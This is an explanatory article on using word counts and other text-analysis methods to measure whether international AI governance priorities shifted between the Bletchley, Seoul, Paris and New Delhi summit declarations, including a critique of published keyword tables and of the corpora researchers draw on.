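# Measuring shifts in international AI governance priorities with quantitative text analysis

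## What is being measured, and what would count as a shift?

Quantitative text analysis turns documents into numbers, usually counts of words or labelled passages, so that researchers can compare many documents by the same rule. Political scientists developed much of it by studying party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. Since 2023, governments have given them new material in summit declarations, joint statements and national strategies on the governance of artificial intelligence, meaning the rules, standards and promises that states use to try to steer the technology.

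Observers who read these documents without counting anything mostly agree on how their priorities were changing up to early 2026. In the CSIS commentary *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli saw a "significant narrative shift" at the Paris summit of February 2025, away from safety and towards "action", which in practice meant adoption. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, goes further and describes a shift in global consensus. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the same trend continuing at the New Delhi summit, with diffusion and development as the new main themes.

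The texts partly support this. The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". Nine months later, nine governments, seven of which had endorsed the New Delhi text, signed a declaration in Paris that refers to model misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and loss of control. Priorities may have moved away from safety and back within a year. Or they may have hardly moved, and the two texts may differ because different people wrote them for different occasions.

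### The summits and their texts

Four of the five meetings in the table belong to a series that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that continues in Geneva in 2027. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the fifth, a separate meeting, in November 2026 on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Because two of the meetings were in Paris, the February 2025 text is the "2025 Paris statement" from here on, and the November 2026 text is the "2026 Paris declaration".

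| Date | Host | Main text | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None among the leading AI powers |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, from both |
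| 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi | 88 countries and organisations, soon 91 | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley |
| 9 November 2026 | France | Paris Call (or Declaration) on AI safety and security | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil-society bodies at first; 9 states on the next day's list | United States, China; Google and Meta among companies |

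The early figures are straightforward. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full list of countries, with a note on New Zealand. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both Seoul texts. China sent a delegation to Seoul. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists it among the participants in the ministers' sessions, but not among the governments that adopted the statement. China signed again in Paris the following year, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

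Counts of signatories to the 2025 Paris statement differ between sources. The figure of 58 countries comes from the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and the organisation Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Late signatures and copying errors probably explain most of these differences.

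The list of countries and organisations that joined the New Delhi Declaration kept growing after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the total as 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The copy in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it must date from between those two counts.

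The title and wording of the 2026 Paris declaration differ between copies, so anyone counting its words has to decide which copy to treat as the text. The French presidency's version is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the original six states. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the company Sakana AI and all the civil-society signatories. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results in "risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy does not include "verification".

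A government's refusal to sign a declaration needs to be interpreted as carefully as a signature. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government refused in 2025 because, according to a spokesperson, the statement did not address hard enough questions about national security. By CSIS's account, the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, so the two governments rejected the same text for different reasons. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States still did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

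### Safety, rights and growth

A frame is a way of presenting AI that selects a problem, its cause and its remedy. Three frames matter most in these documents.

In the safety frame, the problem is severe harm from powerful systems, through misuse or through people losing control of them, and the remedies are testing, incident reporting and the ability to shut a model down. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the rights frame, the problem is damage to people's freedoms, privacy or equal treatment caused by how institutions design and use AI, and the remedies are law, transparency and human oversight. The 2025 Paris statement refers to AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical". In the growth frame, the problem is missing out on AI's benefits because of a lack of computing power, skills or connectivity (or, in some versions, heavy regulation),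 and the remedies are investment and wide use. The New Delhi signatories wrote of AI's "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development".

The frames overlap in the most common phrases. "Trustworthy" stands beside "human-centric" and "responsible" in the Bletchley text, where it sounds like rights or safety language. In the New Delhi text, trustworthy AI is the foundation for "maximizing societal and economic benefits", which is a growth argument. The 2026 Paris declaration uses "safe adoption", which makes adoption the goal and safety a condition for it, and its opening paragraph describes AI as a driver of economic progress. Much of the 2025 Paris statement, on digital divides, energy use and working conditions, fits none of the three frames well. A researcher who codes that material as growth will find a larger shift towards growth in 2025 than one who gives inclusion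 and sustainability a category of their own.

### Salience, position and priority

Salience is how much of a text or an agenda a writer gives to a subject, whatever the writer thinks about it. Position is where the writer stands on a question, such as whether control of AI should be stricter or looser. Salience, position and frame can each change without the others, so each needs its own measure. At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and Macron replied, in effect, that Europe needed its rules "for AI to move forward". Both men made regulation salient and took opposite positions on it, yet Macron defended regulation in the growth frame, as something that helps the industry.

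A priority, by contrast, is something a government will make sacrifices for. Diplomatic texts are weak evidence of priorities because diplomats write them so that nobody has to choose. The leaders at Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", so they did not have to rank the three. The 2025 Paris statement lists six "main priorities", but signing it did not oblige any government to sacrifice one for another. In New Delhi the signatories described nearly every initiative they mentioned as voluntary or non-binding. The United States endorsed that declaration even though its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as Brookings reported. A signature that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of what a government wants most. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement may be better evidence,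 because it risked harming the country's reputation on safety, as critics said at once.

### From text to numbers

A corpus is the collection of texts that a study measures. After choosing a corpus, the researcher picks a unit of analysis, the piece of text to which each number belongs. The unit can be a whole document, a paragraph or a sentence, and the choice changes the result. For example, the first paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration mentions safe AI, the protection of human rights and inclusive economic growth. If the whole paragraph is one unit, the researcher has to assign it to a single frame or split it by some rule. Using sentences as units only partly solves the problem, because rights and growth appear in the same sentence.

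The next step is to make a table with a row for each unit and a column for each word. Here is a small example with four fragments of the summit texts and a few word columns.

| Fragment | AI | safe, safety | risk, risks | innovation | adoption | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "AI also poses significant risks, including in those domains of daily life" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
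| Seoul: "We affirm that safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| New Delhi: "AI holds the potential to uplift all sections of society" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Paris 2026: "Our ambition is to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

A real table has thousands of columns, one for every distinct word in the corpus. It discards word order, so the Seoul row no longer shows that safety is mentioned as a support for innovation. The New Delhi row has a zero in every column meant to detect a frame, although most readers would immediately recognise the growth frame. A column for "uplift" would have detected it, but someone would have had to think of including it.

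Raw counts favour long documents, so researchers convert them to rates:

rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (occurrences of the word ÷ all words in the text)

Ten mentions of "safety" amount to 12.5 per 1,000 words in an 800-word declaration, but only 5 per 1,000 in a 2,000-word ministerial statement.

Researchers can measure shifts in governance priorities with four families of methods. Dictionary methods count words from a fixed list that the researcher chose as signs of a frame or subject. Topic models find groups of words or passages that tend to go together, without a list of subjects set in advance. Scaling places texts on a line, for instance from safety to growth, by their relative word frequencies. Agenda coding assigns each passage to a category in a written codebook and tracks each category's share over time.

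A study's numbers are useful only if its measure is both reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives the same answer when repeated, so two people who code the same paragraphs with the same codebook should mostly agree, as should two runs of the same program. Word counts are very reliable, provided everyone counts the same copy of the text. A valid measure captures what it is said to measure, and word counts are much weaker in this respect. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers praise AI's potential for "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents". A dictionary of safety terms scores two hits in that phrase, even though it describes AI as a source of protection rather than danger.

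Human readers and word counts can disagree in both directions. Caroli judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents of the 2025 summit, although "safe" and "safety" both occur several times in the 2025 Paris statement. The Brookings commentary found that safety was still present in New Delhi, citing the declaration's sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", although the declaration does not contain the string "safe". Neither reader was careless, because both were judging a concept, and a word count is only a proxy for it.

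### What a real shift would have to look like

To show that priorities shifted, a researcher would need to find that the same actors, writing comparable texts, changed their emphasis by more than measurement error. Each of these conditions is hard to meet with the summit texts.

The actors change from one meeting to the next. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and the New Delhi declaration had 91, while the 2026 Paris meeting involved a handful of states together with AI companies. Restricting the comparison to governments that signed both texts is of limited help, because a joint declaration gives every signatory, including the United States, China and the EU in the case of New Delhi, the same score.

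Small counts vary a lot by chance. If a word turned up at random at a steady rate, its counts *a* and *b* in two texts of equal length would typically differ by about √(*a* + *b*). Twelve mentions against six is a gap of 6, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 4, so a halving of the rate at these counts is weak evidence of a shift. A count of zero is slightly stronger evidence. The New Delhi declaration has roughly 900 words, and a word with an underlying rate of 3.3 per 1,000 would be absent from about one such text in twenty. But diplomats don't choose words at random. The Indian organisers had a working group on "safe and trusted AI", while the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". If someone made that substitution on purpose, the missing word is evidence of a decision, though the count alone doesn't establish whose decision it was or why.

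Two documents from the 2024 Seoul summit give a rough measure of how much the kind of text matters. All ten countries in the leaders' declaration of 21 May also signed the ministers' statement of 22 May, and their priorities can hardly have changed overnight. Yet only the ministers' statement mentions chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight, and "misalignment". The word "misalignment" was therefore already in one of the two Seoul documents before it seemed to mark a return to safety in Paris in 2026. A difference between two declarations from different years has to be clearly larger than the difference between the Seoul documents before it can count as evidence of a shift in priorities.

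## Which texts are available, and whose priorities do they record?

Leaders and ministers at the Seoul summit named different dangers on consecutive days, probably because they were writing different kinds of text. Anyone comparing texts therefore needs to know what each kind is for and who approves it. Diplomats negotiate a summit declaration until every signatory can accept it. A ministry writes a national strategy to plan spending and attract investors, and a minister or the cabinet approves it. A leader's speech records what one office wanted said on one day. A summit programme lists the sessions the host accepted, many of them run by outside organisations.

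A leader's speech and a joint declaration can record different priorities even when they are only a day apart. On 19 February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the leaders' plenary with three proposals for ethical AI, two of which concerned safety. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he asked for safety rules that people can see and verify. He also retold the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses the world's resources to make them. The next day, governments adopted a New Delhi declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Researchers might reach opposite conclusions about whether India had dropped the subject, depending on which text they read.

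### Summit declarations and company commitments

The six main summit texts are short, and governments publish all of them in English on their own websites.

Researchers can also find some of these texts in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, but its entries are a poor substitute for the texts themselves. The entry for the 2025 Paris statement, Digital Policy Alert's *G7* (2025), names the African Union, the EU, the G20, the G7 and the United Nations as the bodies that adopted it, although the United States and the United Kingdom, which belong to both the G7 and the G20, refused to sign. The database's staff also put the statement under "design and testing standards", although it is largely about inclusion and sustainability. For New Delhi, Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* gives 87 countries on 20 February, while IANS reported 88 countries and organisations for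 the next day.

Company commitments are a separate kind of text, even when companies and governments meet at the same summit. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024, and ten joined the 2026 Paris declaration. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO AGORA*, a searchable archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University, has a collection of pledges and policy documents from leading companies. A company's own policy is probably better evidence of its priorities than a declaration it signed alongside nine states, because it can publish the policy without anyone else's agreement. However, it also wrote the policy with regulators and customers in mind.

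### Summit programmes and transcripts

A summit adopts one or two declarations but holds many sessions, each with a title, a date and a list of speakers, so session records offer a larger sample. Digital Watch, a digital policy site, publishes pages on New Delhi sessions with a summary, a speaker list and a transcript. The United Nations publishes similar records for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The transcript of one session, *AI opportunities and implications*, is available as plain text and as JSON, a format that programs can read directly.

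The transcripts need cleaning before any counting. Speech-recognition software produced the UN transcripts, and the UN warns that they are not official records. The software misspelled the name of Estonia's president, Alar Karis, as "Alaa Kariis". In the New Delhi plenary transcript, Mauritius's prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, appears as "Dr. Ram Gulamji". Errors like these would make it hard to match speakers by name across summits. Several lines occur twice. Long stretches of Modi's speech are in Hindi spelled in Latin letters, and part of President Lula's is in Portuguese. An English keyword dictionary would still find "safety rules" and "paper clip" in the Hindi passages, because Modi used the English words, but it would not find "paper clip" in Digital Watch's English summary, which omits the example.

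Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact Rethinking AI Governanc* [sic] (2026) covers an hour-long session that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, ran in New Delhi. A count of session titles would include it as a safety session in the Indian programme. However, the society's policy council hosted it and argued that people too often define AI safety in narrow technical terms. The title is evidence of the society's priorities, and of the Indian government's only to the extent that its organisers gave the session a slot.

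Transcripts contain things that a declaration never would. In the same session, the computer scientist Wendy Hall predicted that "some sort of platitude statement" would come out that day. According to Digital Watch's summary, she also mentioned a network that has "measurement" in its name instead of "safety" because of political preferences. She complained that the summit was too big, and she was due on three panels at the same time. A programme that large will include a session on almost any subject, so a researcher would have to compare the share of sessions on safety across summits rather than the number.

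Member states had more say over the agenda at the UN dialogue. The organisers took the themes from a General Assembly resolution, and the theme of the July session listed social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI. In her opening remarks, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme pointed out that the environment was missing and asked for it to be on the next agenda. Someone coding only the titles would miss this priority, which appears in the first few minutes of the transcript.

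A sensible coding scheme would therefore record who ran each session, so that sessions run by the host government could be analysed separately from those run by companies, universities or international bodies. It would still miss the sessions the host rejected, since programmes list only accepted ones. The coding studies of AI governance described below all use formal documents rather than programmes. Digital Watch's pages list "major discussion points", but the categories differ from session to session, so the points cannot be added up across one summit or across all four.

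### National strategies

National strategies are longer than declarations, and each comes from a single government. How many there are depends on the definition. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) includes only documents that are strictly about AI and apply to a whole country, which excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI. It found 95 countries with such a strategy by the end of 2025, up from 68 at the end of 2022. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) counts more than 80 by mid-2025 and analyses 25 of them. An earlier Stimson Center report used a broader definition and collected 213 documents from 54 countries. It included reports from ministries and national commissions, so its collection mixes advice to governments with decisions by them.

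Restricting a corpus to English excludes many countries. After dropping strategies that were not public or not in English, Faveri and Bhasin had 74 national strategies left. They counted updated versions separately, so at least 21 of the 95 countries are missing from their results. Governments that publish for foreign investors are more likely to issue an English version, which may tilt any English-only corpus towards the growth frame. *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022) describes an earlier tool, the consultancy PwC's "strategy radar", that could also handle only English documents. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, used it to compare policies.

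The search for the radar's documents at first covered the whole web, then narrowed to the repository of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That repository is now the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which anyone can browse. According to the OECD, it has over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. Official contact points in the countries and the OECD's own experts add and update the entries (OECD, 2025), so a government helps choose which of its policies appear.

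The entries are summaries, so counting their words would measure how a contact point described a policy. The date an entry was added can also be misleading. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes a body that governments founded in June 2020, but a contact point added the entry on 18 May 2026. A chart of entries by date added would put this 2020 policy in the middle of the period when priorities supposedly turned back towards safety.

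x.Machina, an open platform for mapping governance documents, has a narrower set. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, took the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries from it and scored the texts on eight themes. One strategy per country makes countries easy to compare, but it removes any earlier version against which to measure a change. They are frank about how much hangs on the choice of document. For the United States they used the 2025 Action Plan, and they note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map.

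The mix of countries publishing strategies also changes from year to year. *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual statistical report on AI, the AI Index, finds that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024. If strategies from 2024 emphasize skills and connectivity more than those from 2019, that may be because poorer countries wrote more of them. A researcher can avoid this problem by including only countries that have published at least two strategies, but the sample will be much smaller.

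### Law and policy databases

Laws take governments more effort than declarations, so they are better evidence of priorities, but they are harder to collect. The largest open archive of full texts specifically about AI is probably AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in 2024. CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool* reports that it holds more than 1,000 documents and lists Purdue University, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University as partners. Anyone can download the whole archive, with texts, summaries and tags. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is version 1.30.0, from 16 June 2026.

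Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, explain how documents get in. Staff search official compilations such as Congress.gov, other trackers including the OECD's, and informal lists by researchers. One person then decides whether each document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. Three of the rules matter for anyone measuring priorities:

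- Passing mentions and "findings of Congress" do not count as substantive. Legislators put much of their reasoning about why AI is dangerous or promising in such passages, so a law that has AI only there never enters the archive.
- General laws, for example on civil rights or securities, are out even where they apply to AI. Countries that regulate AI mainly through existing law will seem to care less about it than they do.
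- Staff split large acts into parts. The annual US defence authorisation act becomes many AGORA documents, so the number of documents in a given year partly reflects how Congress packages its laws.

The archive is also mostly American. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists the skew towards US law and policy among the archive's main limitations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies AGORA's documents with a language model, describes them as predominantly US government proposals in English, most of them federal. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) took only US public-sector documents from AGORA and still had 883. Trends in AGORA as a whole therefore mostly reflect US federal activity. Bills are a reasonable sign of what members of Congress want to be seen doing, but most never become law.

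Digital Policy Alert is broader. Its staff have recorded over 16,000 policy changes since 2021 in more than 50 jurisdictions, from first draft to repeal, using official sources and a two-step review. Only some of these concern AI, as the database also covers data protection, content moderation and digital taxes. A slide deck from the St.Gallen Endowment, which runs the database, lists its scope as the G20, the EU's members, Switzerland, six countries in Southeast Asia and eight in Africa. Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*, record that the eight African countries were added in February 2025, together with a new category for government access to data. Unless staff also entered those countries' earlier measures, totals will jump in 2025 even if no government became more active. Restricting a time series to countries in the database from the start avoids this jump.

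The choice of unit also matters. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the AI Index's count of AI laws in G20 countries, which uses data from Digital Policy Alert. The count includes only enacted laws and counts each law once, however many AI provisions it has. The US defence act would add one to this count but a whole collection of documents to AGORA.

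For countries that both of these cover poorly, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides an open dataset of 101 instruments with publication dates and adoption status. The dataset is new, and its coding is still being revised.

None of these databases is fully independent of the others. AGORA's staff search the OECD's repository, and the AI Index takes its list of laws from Digital Policy Alert, so two databases may agree only because they share a source.

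### General speeches and parliamentary records

Every September, representatives of the UN's member states speak in the General Debate of the General Assembly. In *Words to unite nations*, Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi (2025) describe the speeches as addressing the issues that governments consider most important in global politics. Their collection has over 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, including some that no longer exist, from 1946 to the present. Anyone can search the speeches by country, topic, word or year through the United Nations General Debate Corpus' *UN Speeches*. A government that devotes a paragraph to AI gives up a paragraph on something else. Because no host picks the subject and nearly every country speaks on the same occasion each year, these speeches come closest to a controlled comparison.

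The drawback is that the speeches also cover wars, debt and climate change, so many will contain one sentence on AI or none. That is enough to measure salience but gives little material for measuring frames. The United Nations' own dataset covers 1946 to 2024. The debate takes place in September and the Bletchley summit was in November 2023, so the dataset contains only one debate from after Bletchley. A researcher would have to add 2025 and 2026, the years in dispute. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) collects over 100,000 Security Council speeches, also up to 2024, but the Council's members decide what it discusses, and AI comes up only as a security matter.

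Parliamentary records capture what legislators say, including those in the opposition, so they show what a country's politicians are arguing about more than what its government wants. In an earlier edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI counted mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 75 countries and found 1,889 in 2024, an average of about 25 per country, up from 1,557 in 2023. The total has grown more than ninefold since 2016, which is good evidence that AI has become more salient. The count doesn't measure whether safety became a higher or lower priority, because it treats a mention in a speech demanding a ban the same as one in a speech demanding subsidies.

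### How the choice of documents shapes a result

A small open corpus makes the effect of selection easy to see. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines how supranational bodies describe successful AI. It covers only formal policies, guidelines and regulations explicitly about AI, published between January 2018 and August 2025. This left 13 documents, which are openly available on Zenodo. Eight come from EU bodies: four guidelines by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, the EU AI Act, and three guidelines on the Act. The other five come from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe.

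A theme that occurred in all eight EU documents and nowhere else would appear in 61% of the corpus and look like a majority view among international bodies. If each of the six issuers counted equally, the figure would fall to 17%. A theme that all five other bodies shared and the EU ignored would rise from 38% to 83%. Both weightings are valid, but the first measures the share of documents and the second the share of institutions, so readers need to know which one a percentage refers to.

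Golpayegani and colleagues attribute the EU's share of the corpus to its long history of work on trustworthy AI. The corpus suits their aim of finding themes, but it would be a poor way to measure a shift in priorities. The EU's early documents are ethics guidelines and its later ones are the AI Act and advice on applying it, so a trend across the 13 documents would largely follow the EU's legislative calendar. The inclusion rule also excludes summit texts, because governments issue them jointly rather than through a supranational body. The corpus therefore omits the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul and 2025 Paris summits, though all three took place within the period it covers.

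Few of the collections follow the same authors through the same kind of text at several dates, with one rule of selection throughout.

| Collection | Size and years | Who chooses the texts | Change over time or snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Six main texts, 2023–2026 | Host and signatories | Change in agreed wording only; signatories differ each time |
| Summit programmes and transcripts | Many sessions per summit | Host, outside organisers, sponsors | Snapshot of each summit; comparison needs a record of who ran each session |
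| UN Global Dialogue transcripts | First meeting, July 2026 | Member states set the themes | Snapshot until the next meeting, in 2027 |
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | Over 1,300 initiatives | National contact points and OECD experts | Change, if dated by the policy and not by the entry |
| Faveri and Bhasin's strategies | 74 national, 3 regional, 2017–2025 | Researchers; English only | Change for countries with two or more versions |
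| x.Machina strategies | 56 countries, latest version | Platform's founders | Snapshot |
| AGORA | Over 1,000 documents | CSET and university partners | Change for US federal texts; snapshot elsewhere |
| Digital Policy Alert | Over 16,000 policy changes since 2021 | Its own staff | Change, for countries covered from the start |
| Golpayegani and colleagues' corpus | 13 documents, 2018–2025 | Researchers | Snapshot |
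| UN General Debate Corpus | Over 10,000 speeches since 1946 | Nobody selects; all speeches enter | Change, mainly in salience |
| AI Index count of parliamentary mentions | 75 countries, 2016–2024 | Stanford's AI Index team | Change in salience only |

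## What do word counts show about the summit declarations?

The summit declarations are short enough to count by hand. Dictionary counting, the simplest of the four families of methods, works like this:

1. Choose the categories, such as safety and growth, and write down the words that will count as signs of each. Doing this before seeing any results stops researchers from picking the words that give the answer they expect.
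2. Set a matching rule. A search for the whole word "safe" finds only that word, while a search for everything that starts with "safe" also finds "safety" and "safeguards".
3. Remove everything outside the agreed text. For example, the web page on which the Government of the Netherlands published the 2026 Paris declaration has the title in five places and the opening sentence in three hidden fields. It also has a field called "rights", for the copyright licence, although the declaration never uses that word.
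4. Count the matches and convert them to rates per 1,000 words.
5. Read the matches in context to see how many are really about the subject.

The table gives hand counts made for this reference. They cover each declaration from first sentence to last, including section headings but not the title, footnotes or list of signatories. "Risk-based", "risk-assessment" and "pro-innovation" count as matches, while "safeguards" and "fail-safe" do not. The Bletchley text is the UK government's copy, and the Seoul text is from the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The 2025 Paris text is the Prime Minister of Canada's copy, and the New Delhi text is the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

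| Text | Words (about) | safe, safety | risk, risks | rights | growth, innovation, innovative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 18 (15.9) | 3 (2.6) | 4 (3.5) |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 682 | 12 (17.6) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.5) | 5 (7.3) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 795 | 6 (7.5) | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 4 (5.0) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (7.7) |
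| Paris, November 2026 | 880 | 6 (6.8) | 13 (14.8) | 0 | 3 (3.4) |

The "risk" column fits the usual account. The rate falls at every summit until it reaches zero in New Delhi, then returns almost to the Bletchley level in November 2026.

The "safety" column fits it less well. The rate is highest at Seoul, because the leaders used some form of the summit's slogan of safety, innovation and inclusivity five times. Another four of the twelve matches are in names, such as the AI Safety Summit and the title of a UN resolution. The Paris declaration of November 2026 uses "safe" and "safety" slightly less often than the 2025 Paris statement, from which commentators thought safety had disappeared. But the 2026 signatories went back to writing about risks, and used that word almost twelve times as often as the 2025 signatories. A researcher who counted only "safe" and "safety" would miss this change.

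The counts in the growth column barely change. Of New Delhi's seven matches, one is "Innovative" in the name of a set of principles and two are in section headings. Excluding headings and the word "innovative", the five texts have 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3 matches. By this dictionary's counts, the governments wrote less about safety and risk but not noticeably more about growth.

### Two published counts

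The best-known published comparison of the declarations is probably the table in Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a web page on the summit and its predecessors. The table counts a dozen groups of keywords across the first four summits, and its Bletchley figures are several times larger than those above.

| Words counted | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris 2025 | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
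| safe, safety: Abraham | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| safe, safety: declaration alone | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| risk, risks: Abraham | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| risk, risks: declaration alone | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| rights: Abraham | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| rights: declaration alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Both 82 and 15 can be called the Bletchley count because "Bletchley" can mean the summit or the declaration. Abraham describes his material as "major outcome documents", and the British hosts published three more papers alongside the declaration. The longest, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), has about 39 safety words. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), on an agreement between governments and companies to test new models, has about 23. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) has three, all in the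 summit's name. With the declaration's 15, the total is about 80, or slightly more if "safely" counts. The four papers mention risk about 60 times, compared with Abraham's 57. He most likely added up these four, although the match is not exact.

The declaration was the only text that all 28 countries and the EU agreed to. The British government used the *Chair's Summary* to report what others had said and add its own priorities. If Abraham did pool the four papers, fewer than one in five of his Bletchley safety words come from the text that China, India and the United States agreed to.

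The Seoul figure seems to have a similar explanation. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration, contains 15 safety words and mentions risk once. Together, the declaration and annex have 27 safety words and 5 mentions of risk, so Abraham must have counted another document with about 11 safety words and 21 mentions of risk. The most likely candidate is the set of company pledges from the same summit, which are largely about setting thresholds for intolerable risk. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classes them as applying mainly to the private sector. If Abraham did count the pledges, companies rather than governments supplied most of the risk language in the Seoul column.

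Abraham's Paris and New Delhi figures for these words match those for each summit's declaration alone. His table therefore probably compares four papers from Bletchley with three from Seoul, one from Paris and one from New Delhi, which would mean that part of the fall comes from counting fewer documents. He calculates that safety references dropped by 84.2% between Seoul and Paris, while their rate in the declarations alone fell by 57%. From Bletchley to Paris, his figures fall by 93% and the rate by 43%.

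Pooling a summit's outputs is reasonable for measuring what the summit produced, but the same rule has to apply to every summit. A pooled count for New Delhi would have to include its other outputs, such as a voluntary guidance note on trusted AI. Abraham's table also has no row for growth or adoption, so it can show governments moving away from safety but not what they moved towards.

Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA (2026), made the other published observation, that the New Delhi declaration never uses "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley text repeats both. A check of the official copy confirms this. However, her one quotation from the declaration, "potential security aspects remain important", is slightly wrong. In the official text, deepening our understanding of those aspects "remains important", which is a weaker statement than calling the security problems important.

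### What a dictionary misses and what it wrongly catches

A dictionary's precision is the share of its matches that are about the subject, and its recall is the share of relevant passages it finds. A longer dictionary usually has higher recall and lower precision.

"Security" is the obvious word to add to the safety list, because the New Delhi declaration uses "secure" or "security" four times, including in the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Counting both words raises New Delhi's score from zero to 4.4 per 1,000 words. The five declarations use the two words 13 times in total, and 10 of those uses are about making AI systems secure, a precision of 77%. The other three are "food security" in the Bletchley declaration, which is its only use of either word, and the UN Security Council and "secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers in the 2026 Paris declaration.

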